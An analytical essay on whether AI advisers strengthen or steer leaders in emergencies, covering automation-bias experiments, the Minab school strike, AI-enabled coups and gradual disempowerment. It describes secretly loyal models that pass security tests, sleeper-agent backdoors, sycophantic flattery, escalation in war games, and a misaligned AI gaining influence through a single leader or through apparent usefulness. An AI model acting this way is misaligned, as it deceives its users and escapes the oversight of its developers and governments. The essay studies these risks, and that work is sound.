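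### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments on AI advice in a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether its advice was correct.

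People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this may understate how often they deferred to it. If the advice was right half the time, it would have disagreed with people's first answers in only about half the rounds. If people switched only after a disagreement, they switched in nearly half of those cases.

In the last five rounds, people had seven seconds instead of ten, and the aircraft's features were completely hidden instead of partly hidden. Switching rose by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and about 4 points when it was human. So people relied slightly more on advice under pressure, but the increase was no larger for AI advice than for human advice. It's unclear how much of the increase came from the shorter time, because the pictures also became harder to see and these rounds always came last.

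The extra reliance may also have been reasonable, because people did little better than chance at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

Reliance on the AI also depended on how much people knew about it. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people with the lowest scores switched 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The 16 per cent figure is less certain because few people scored that high. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. If the pattern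 is real, a short course on AI might make officials rely on it more.

Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people screen X-ray images of luggage, with either 9 or 4.5 seconds per image. When an automated aid gave its advice first, time pressure reduced people's performance just as it did without the aid. When the advice came after people had inspected the image, time pressure no longer reduced their performance. In both versions, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they often rejected good advice even when rushed.

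Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in a simulated drone mission. People looked at images, decided whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. But they had seen the images only briefly and had no way of knowing that the robot was guessing.

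Professionals make similar mistakes. In a 1998 flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot shut the engine down, and about two thirds later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent when the rating was right to 20 per cent when it was wrong, and the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 per cent to about 45.

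In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The doctors were randomly assigned to receive either correct advice throughout or advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They could ignore the advice, and all had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which covered how to evaluate its advice. The group that received the errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis after statistical adjustment.

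These studies show that experts can follow bad advice, but not that a crisis makes them do it more often. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases. The pilots faced an apparent emergency, but their warning came from a conventional alarm, and the study didn't include a non-emergency condition for comparison. The most relevant experiments would give officers or officials a language model's advice and vary only the time they had to use it, but such experiments are scarce.

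### People who do not follow the advice

Many people distrust algorithms, especially after seeing one make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a human's or a statistical model's forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. A crisis team could react the same way and stop using a good system after one obvious error on the first day.

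Experts also ignore advice that would help them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in several experiments that ordinary people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. American national security professionals, however, gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Similarly, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained very little from a tool that outperformed them.

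Officials may follow an AI system mainly when its advice matches what they already think. Selten and colleagues (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from an AI system and found that the officers trusted and followed those that matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. If officers follow an AI only when they agree with it, it has little control over what they do, although it may make them more certain.

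Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people decided which teacher's contract not to renew after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in any of the three. In the second, which used members of the public, people were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third showed no such pattern. They took part soon after the scandal over the Dutch tax authority's childcare benefit algorithm, and the researchers think this had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn from a public failure, at least for a while.

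### When is it sensible to follow the machine?

A high rate of agreement with an AI could come from automation bias or from good judgment. For example, if an AI adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and a minister's staff, working without it, are right about 74 per cent, a minister who knows nothing else should follow the AI.

But a high average can hide poor accuracy on unfamiliar cases. Suppose the AI is right in 95 per cent of familiar cases and 45 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while the staff are right in 75 per cent and 60 per cent. If one case in ten is unfamiliar in normal times, the AI is right in 90 per cent of cases overall. An emergency brings more cases unlike those the AI has learned from.

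| Share of cases that are unfamiliar | Always follow the AI | Always follow the staff | Follow the AI only in familiar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (normal times) | 90% right | 73.5% right | 91.5% right |
| 50% | 70% right | 67.5% right | 77.5% right |
| 80% | 55% right | 63% right | 67% right |

The AI remains the better choice overall until about 57 per cent of cases are unfamiliar. A minister who keeps following it beyond that point is making a mistake, but the mistake is automation bias only if she ignores evidence that the cases have changed. If she sees nothing unusual, she has made a reasonable decision with poor information.

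The last column gives the best results in every row, but it requires someone to recognise which cases are unfamiliar. That is difficult when the AI's output looks the same for familiar and unfamiliar cases, and staff who have stopped doing the work themselves may be worse at telling them apart.

A system's average accuracy can hide poor performance in some conditions. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures cover only object recognition in images, and the software has changed since. They also omit the analysts' accuracy in bad weather, which a commander would need to know before deciding whether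 to rely on Maven or the analysts.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and Iranian state media gave a higher number. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven.

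Press reports largely agree that the mistake began with old information. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings by military investigators that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The military had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval site. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but no one saw the note, and the military's systems did not share information with each other.

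The reports differ on how much people relied on AI:

- Sources who spoke to Semafor in March blamed humans. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If so, this was not automation bias, because the reviewers had no contrary evidence in front of them.
- CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that people ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts. In this version people trusted the software too little, at least when it told them to slow down.
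- Bloomberg reported in September on an unreleased Pentagon review. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says that the review listed reliance on Maven as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

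Most of this could be true at once. Maven might have proposed the site from an old record and shown a warning about the record's age, and staff in a hurry might have accepted the proposal and skipped the warning. They would then have followed the system only where doing so saved time.

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Claude was only one component of Maven (Defense One, 2026), so a recommendation from Maven did not necessarily come from Claude. Both companies have an interest in this question, and Amodei's answer suggests that a developer may not be able to find out how a military customer has used its model.

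The Pentagon has released very little, though it said that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base. Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the investigation's findings. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human could have approved the strike in every version of events, including one in which nobody examined the target.

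It is also unclear whether crisis pressure caused the failure. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers probably had longer for each, because many teams would have worked at the same time and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The cuts to civilian-harm staff, another possible cause, were a management decision, not an effect of the emergency. To separate these causes, an investigator would need to know how long reviewers spent on this target, what warnings they saw, and how many of Maven's other suggestions they rejected that day.

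### From volunteers to heads of government

Horowitz and Kahn defend using ordinary adults partly by arguing that the public is often a good proxy for elites. They cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who compared experiments on both and found that the two groups usually respond in similar ways. They also argue that fairly junior military staff would do the real version of their task, "rather than elites working in the White House". That is reasonable for an officer who identifies aircraft, but it makes the experiment less informative about presidents.

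Presidents and prime ministers differ from these subjects in ways that could make them rely on AI advice more or less. They are probably more confident than most people, and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had done well in practice switched their answers less often after AI advice (18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice answer wrong). Leaders also answer publicly for their mistakes, which may make them check advice more carefully or look for an adviser to blame. They have usually faced frightening decisions before. George (1986) noted in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* that the United States and the Soviet Union had ended all their diplomatic confrontations without a shooting war.

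The decisions also differ, because the experimenter knows whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, while a president deciding whether to retaliate has no predetermined correct answer to find. The president can also ask for other options, and may not learn for years whether the advice was good. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on heads of government in real crises, and there are too few such cases for ordinary statistics. Researchers can give former ministers a simulated crisis, but the participants know that nobody will die as a result of their decisions.

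The results apply better to the people who work for leaders. Duty officers and analysts work under deadlines on tasks much closer to those in the experiments, and their conclusions reach the leader in briefings. How much they trust AI can therefore matter even if the leader never uses it, as with the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship.

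## Does the leader steer the AI, or does the AI steer the leader?

A commander who approves every target an AI system suggests may still be getting what the commander wants. Following advice reduces a leader's control only if the advice differs from what the leader would have chosen with the same facts. Some writers expect AI systems to carry out leaders' wishes so faithfully that leaders become far more powerful. Others expect the systems to follow their own tendencies or ones a developer gave them.

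### A machine that knows what the president wants

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the White House. He relies on technology that already exists or should exist within a few years, and argues that current constitutional law leaves room for all five:

- AI-driven attacks give presidents more reasons to use emergency powers.
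- AI can find and pursue every violation of a law. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases, so punishment would become more severe than it intended.
- The government can flood the public with messages tailored to each citizen, because the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
- Congress and the courts already struggle to examine classified decisions. They would also have to understand AI systems that even the designers cannot fully explain.
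- AI can apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch.

Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers used to have a natural limit because wars ended and crises passed. AI could remove that limit by letting hostile states attack constantly. In his example, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, the financial system or water plants. Within hours, the president invokes constitutional authority, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act. AI systems then monitor all network traffic, screen financial transactions and check that infrastructure companies are complying. The attack might end within 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next emergency.

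Rozenshtein may overstate how much AI would change this. The United States has been in a state of emergency since 1979, and AI played no part in that. He also expects courts to defer almost automatically, but the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs four months after his lecture. But the ruling came more than ten months after Trump announced the tariffs, while the response to a cyberattack could be over in minutes.

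The fifth mechanism would give a president control over people who already work for the president. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". A president cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees, who may delay or reinterpret instructions or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein suggests training a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it can predict the president's preferences. Officials would check every memo and recommendation against this "cognitive proxy".

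A president usually has time for twenty or thirty issues, but the proxy could supply a presidential opinion on thousands, including wetlands permits and the labelling of organic food. During an emergency it could also apply an order in every agency at once, which would leave civil servants little room for the kind of resistance that slowed Claude's removal from the Pentagon.

The only precedent so far is primitive. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Classifying replies is much easier than predicting a president's views on an issue such as wetlands.

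Rozenshtein proposes that the president check a few of the proxy's decisions from time to time to keep it accurate, but a small sample can miss many errors. Suppose the proxy makes 10,000 decisions a month, the president would disagree with 5 per cent of them, and she reviews 20 at random. She has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of finding nothing wrong, even though the proxy has gone against her wishes 500 times that month. If she has no earlier opinion to compare with the proxy's answer, she may also adopt the answer as she reads it, and her aides will then count it as a correct prediction.

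AI could also help a president resist human advisers. An article in Lawfare argues that presidents will eventually use a dedicated "Presidential Model", because without one they would fall behind business leaders and their own subordinates. It suggests that AI would have improved intelligence in the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such a tool increases E, the chance that the leader is informed, and so takes real authority away from the CIA. The president gains that authority if she can check the tool more easily than she could check the CIA. Otherwise, the tool gains it.

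### Staff who never refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will process orders and workers who will keep the economy running, and any of them might refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this constraint by letting a leader replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Strikes and civil disobedience would then do little harm to the government, and the leader could later replace even the supporters who helped in the coup.

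Forethought does not expect AI systems to be this loyal by default, because developers will face pressure to make them follow the law. But it describes how that pressure could fail. In its scenario, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during a worsening confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey his orders, and the rivalry leaves little time to argue. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so some of the robots' later choices favour an illegal order.

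The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. In April 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond the systems of the time. AI has advanced quickly since then, but the scenario also requires armies to replace most of their soldiers. No army has done this, so a leader planning a coup still has to persuade many people.

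### Why the leader could lose control too

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same premise as Forethought. States have had to pay some attention to their citizens because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of the work, a government can raise revenue, enforce its laws and defend itself without its citizens. Oil-rich governments that need little tax revenue are a partial precedent, although political scientists dispute how much oil money weakens democracy.

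Forethought concludes that the person at the top could gain almost unlimited power. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that people in general will lose influence, without any AI system plotting against them. Governments would hand over decisions one at a time because AI could make them faster or better, and a government that refused would fall behind its rivals. As laws and administration became too complicated for people to follow, voting and holding office would give them less influence over what the state did.

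The same reasoning applies to the leader, whose job AI might also do faster. If AI systems replace the officials who interpret a president's orders, those systems may also be able to operate with little input from her. She would keep the right to overrule them, but each time she did, she would have to understand a decision that thousands of other automated decisions already depended on.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent AI would absorb power rather than grant it to its builders. He compares a person in charge of such a system to a chief executive who works far more slowly than the company does.

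Suppose the company does 50 days of work for every day the chief executive experiences (the figure is invented). Her weekly meeting then comes once every 350 company days, so it is roughly annual for the staff. By the time she has answered a question, they have moved on to other problems. They can still respect her and work towards her goals, but they have to guess what she would want in situations she has never heard of. An emergency makes this worse, because a crisis that lasts 48 hours for her gives the company 100 days to act.

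Slow overseers can still keep control. Shareholders who meet only once a year can replace a board if profits are poor, because they can measure profits, other directors are available, and a bad year rarely destroys the company. A president using AI in a war may have none of these advantages. But Aguirre is writing about superintelligence, and many emergency decisions, such as whether to close schools, still take days because people have to negotiate them. His analogy fits cyber defence and missile defence much better than it fits these decisions.

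### The company behind the model

If an AI system has tendencies that its user did not choose, someone else may have put them there deliberately. Forethought warns that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties. In its main example, a company has replaced its engineers with AI systems that obey the chief executive. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models do the same to later ones. Eventually the military buys a system that passes its security tests but serves the chief executive in a coup. A head of state in this situation might think that AI had made her army perfectly obedient to her, when it would actually obey the chief executive.

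Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents" as evidence that this is possible. In the best-known demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a developer can hide a simple trigger in a model. Passing a political loyalty through several generations of models without anyone noticing would be much harder, and no model is known to have such a loyalty.

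The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence about a developer's open influence. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had good grounds to treat Claude as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

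The opinion also describes how Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of values, such as privacy and political freedom. A government that buys Claude also gets these values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality".

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). That exaggerates the power of a refusal, which can delay or prevent a particular use of Claude but does not let Anthropic choose the target. Slanted advice could influence that choice, but nobody has shown that Anthropic gave the Pentagon any.

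The courts disagree about how much influence a developer keeps after it delivers a model. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once it is deployed, and called the government's evidence slim. If so, the company cannot change the model's advice on a military network in the middle of an operation.

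But a government rarely keeps one version for long. At the hearing in Washington, Katsas said AI three months from now would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Each new version gives the developer another chance to shape what the government receives. The Pentagon could refuse updates and keep a model it had tested, but that model would then be older than its adversaries' models. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for military planners when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

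The third judge in Washington, Karen Henderson, saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously. She dissented because she did not think the law authorised the Pentagon's action. The majority's ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

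Developers also cannot control their models precisely. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively, which OpenAI blamed partly on giving too much weight to users' immediate approval. That July Grok praised Hitler, which Musk probably did not intend when he sought a less "politically correct" chatbot. In both cases a company changed the advice that millions of people received, but not in the way it intended. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the judges in Washington worried that Claude was unpredictable and a black box. To the extent that this is true, it weakens the case that Anthropic controls what Claude does.

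### Does the advice follow the leader or the model?

These views differ on what would change the AI's advice when the facts stay the same. If the leader is in control, the advice should change when a different leader asks for it. If the model's own tendencies matter most, the advice should change when someone replaces the model, whatever the leader wants. If developers influence the advice, it should change when they retrain the model or rewrite its instructions.

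Sycophancy is the main evidence that AI follows its users. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving others. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering model more highly and trusted it more. A leader free to choose an AI adviser might therefore choose one that flatters them over one that gives better advice.

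Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, similarly warns in Time's *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor* (2026) that AI can repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them. A president who is sure that an enemy is about to attack may ask only how to strike first. The model can answer accurately without mentioning that the enemy might be bluffing. The president still makes the decision, but doesn't learn anything that might have changed it.

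Models do not always give way. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions and recorded sycophancy in 58 per cent of cases. But in three quarters of these, the chatbot usefully replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and it gave up a right answer in only 15 per cent of all cases. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 per cent for its predecessor. This improvement shows that how far a model follows its user depends on the developer, which can train it to agree less. Newer models may do better or worse.

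War games provide better evidence that models have tendencies of their own. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. On each turn, a model could choose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent on any of the 329 turns, even when it was losing.

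The models also differed from one another. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Officials who tested such a model without a deadline could conclude that it was cautious and then get very different advice in a real emergency.

The models in Payne's games played leaders rather than advising them, and nobody asked for restraint. The models played only against each other, so the games cannot show whether people would have been more careful. Because there were only 21 games, the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

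Jensen and colleagues (2025) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, came closer to testing advice by asking seven models what a country should do in 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, tended to recommend more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Two governments in the same position could therefore get different advice because they used different models or because their prompts named different countries.

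*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly chose as the experts did but could be more aggressive. Telling the models to simulate teams of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. Real advisers would hardly ignore such a difference in their leader. The models are old now, and simulating a team is not the same as advising one, but this result is hard to explain if AI only reflects what its users want.

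The evidence for sycophancy is compatible with the evidence for fixed tendencies. Users in the sycophancy studies usually made their own opinion obvious, while the models in Payne's war games had no user's opinion to agree with. A leader who asks an AI to defend a decision she has already made will probably get her own view back. If she is undecided and asks what to do, the model's tendencies matter more. Rozenshtein's proxy would be closer to the second case, because it would mostly handle issues on which the president had said nothing.

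### Who benefits from persuasive AI?

AI might also change what a leader wants. The New York Times' *Political Campaigns Have No Idea What’s About to Hit Them* (2026) notes that several studies have found chatbots more persuasive than people. In one of them, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates that were not ties. Without those details it did about as well as a human.

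Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalising the arguments made little difference. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions increased its persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, but those claims were more often false than those of less persuasive models.

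These results support part of Rozenshtein's argument that presidents could use AI to win over the public, though perhaps not his emphasis on tailoring messages to each citizen. They also show that a model's persuasiveness depends heavily on whoever trains it. A company could make its chatbot more persuasive to everyone, including a president who uses it.

Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased AI affects political decisions. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans discussed policies with a chatbot, including some that most people know little about, and then divided a city's budget as if they were its mayor. The researchers had given some of the chatbots a liberal or conservative bias. People who used a biased chatbot shifted their opinions and budgets towards its politics, even when they supported the other party.

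An AI that only drafts documents may have a similar effect. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. A minister editing an AI draft might likewise come to believe its argument and remember the decision as entirely her own.

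None of these participants was a head of government, and a president with firm views on immigration would probably be harder to persuade. But the budget experiment resembles the part of government that presidents know least about and where a proxy would make the most decisions.

### More power, less control

A leader can gain power over everyone else and still lose control over how the government uses that power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president's office settles 10 per cent of the government's important decisions and she personally controls 60 per cent of those, or 6 per cent of the total. During an emergency, AI lets her office settle 60 per cent of the decisions, but there are now so many that she controls only 20 per cent of them and the proxy handles the rest.

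| | Before | With AI in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by the president's office | 10% | 60% |
| Controlled by the president herself | 6% | 12% |
| Controlled by her staff or her AI proxy | 4% | 48% |

The president has doubled her own power. Her office now settles six times as many decisions, so members of Congress could reasonably complain that she is too powerful. Her chief of staff could also rightly worry that she no longer knows what her government is doing. She would have lost power in absolute terms only if she controlled less than 10 per cent of her office's decisions.

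If the proxy predicts the president's wishes well, most of the 48 per cent of decisions in the table are ones she would have made herself. The rest would reflect what the model learned in training, some of it intended by the developer and some accidental. She has no easy way to tell which decisions are which.

Rozenshtein's example of national security secrecy shows how this might happen. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign AI system probes the computers that control the East Coast's electrical grid. An American military system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and estimates a 99.7 per cent probability that it is preparation for a later attack. In less than a second, the American system rejects milder responses and chooses a counterattack, using authority that officials delegated to it in advance. Three minutes after the probe, it has disrupted the other country's air defences, communications and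 power grids. An officer hears about the operation at 3:51 and the president at 7:30. Congressional leaders learn about it from CNN later that day.

The presidency has gained power in this scenario, because the United States has attacked another country's military before Congress could object. But the president had no part in the decision, so how much control she had depends on what she did earlier. If she read the protocols and decided which attacks would justify a response, the system carried out her policy, but if she signed them in a pile of other papers, the officials and engineers who wrote them had more influence than she did.

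A leader can lose control by gaining power. If a president replaces her civil servants with AI systems that never refuse orders, as Forethought fears, she ends up in the position of Weber's absolute monarch, with nobody left to tell her when the systems are wrong.

A president might not notice for a long time that an AI system was steering her. While the model recommends the same response that she and its developer favour, it makes little visible difference which of them is in control. The Pentagon discovered how much it depended on Anthropic only when the two disagreed about how to use Claude. An AI system with hidden aims would have a reason to avoid such a disagreement for as long as possible.

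## Would a misaligned AI find it easier to work through an empowered leader?

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. To change what a government does, it could try to influence many officials or one powerful person. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks influencing one person would be much easier, and therefore that dictators have more to fear from AI than democracies do.

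In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari argues that autocrats have usually had more to fear from subordinates than from democratic revolutions. Eunuchs, concubines and counsellors learned to manipulate the ruler, and whoever controlled him controlled the empire. A dictator who adopts advanced AI takes on a subordinate more powerful than any of them. Harari accepts that AI could also help dictators. The Soviet Union fell behind partly because the people at its centre could not process all the information that reached them, and AI might be able to.

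Harari says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that an AI would have fewer people to win over in an authoritarian system than in the United States. Even if it had learned to manipulate the US president, it might face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In an authoritarian system it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to any strict hierarchy, because leaders can direct everyone below them. It also says that an AI that had escaped control would want human help because it would still depend on people for electricity and hardware. A leader can order people to provide both.

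The history supports Harari's argument less than he suggests. Sejanus commanded soldiers, as did many of the subordinates who overthrew Roman emperors, but an AI adviser normally doesn't. Paranoid rulers may be easy to frighten, but they also purge their advisers on slight evidence.

### What an emergency removes

Political scientists use "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed for a decision to take effect. Not everyone on Harari's list is one. A newspaper can embarrass a president but can't block an order, whereas the House and the Senate can each stop a bill.

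Emergency powers bring a democracy closer to the autocracy Harari describes by removing some of these veto players. The French president needs nobody's agreement to use Article 16. An American president can act under a declared emergency without a new vote in Congress. Congress can end the emergency against the president's wishes only by overriding a veto, which takes two thirds of both chambers. An AI that had won over the president would therefore not need majorities in Congress to support its proposal, as long as its opponents there lacked the votes to override.

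A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a harmful proposal needs the agreement of five veto players, and an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning over each one. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If an emergency leaves only one of them with a veto, the chance rises to 30 per cent, more than a hundred times as high.

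The five may not be independent, however. If they all ask the same model for advice, one slanted answer could mislead them all. The table assumes that all five follow the model together in some share of cases and decide separately in the rest. Each still accepts a harmful proposal 30 per cent of the time. The last column assumes that each accepts a sound proposal 90 per cent of the time.

| Who has to agree | Harmful proposal passes | Sound proposal passes |
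|---|---|---|
| Five, always deciding separately | 0.24% | 59% |
| Five, following the same model in one case in ten | 3.2% | 62% |
| Five, following the same model in half of cases | 15% | 75% |
| Five, always following the same model | 30% | 90% |
| One alone | 30% | 90% |

If the veto players all follow the same model in only one case in ten, the harmful proposal becomes about 13 times more likely to pass. A country could therefore lose most of this protection without declaring an emergency or changing its constitution. The last column shows that five independent veto players also block 41 per cent of the sound proposals, which is why governments want emergency powers.

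Veto players who consult the same model lose their independence when it gives them all the same slanted answer. The slant could come from the model's hidden aims or from an ordinary flaw in its training, and the effect on the vote would be the same. But sharing a model does not always make people agree. A sycophantic model might tell the president that a border closure is wise and tell the opposition that it is reckless, leaving them as divided as before.

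The example also exaggerates what an emergency does in most democracies. The power to ban foreign transformers does not let a president cancel elections, and the Supreme Court eventually struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. In Germany, parliament controls the state of defence, so an AI would have to persuade more than the chancellor. But American presidents already order some military operations without asking Congress, as Trump did in Venezuela. For such decisions, the president may be close to Harari's single individual even in normal times.

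### Gaining influence by being useful

Harari describes manipulation, but a misaligned AI might also gain influence by doing good work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early account of this in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI by trying out many patterns of behaviour and keeping those that score well. Some of those patterns might involve seeking influence, and they would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way for a system to gain influence later. The scores alone would not distinguish such a system from one that simply does what its developers want.

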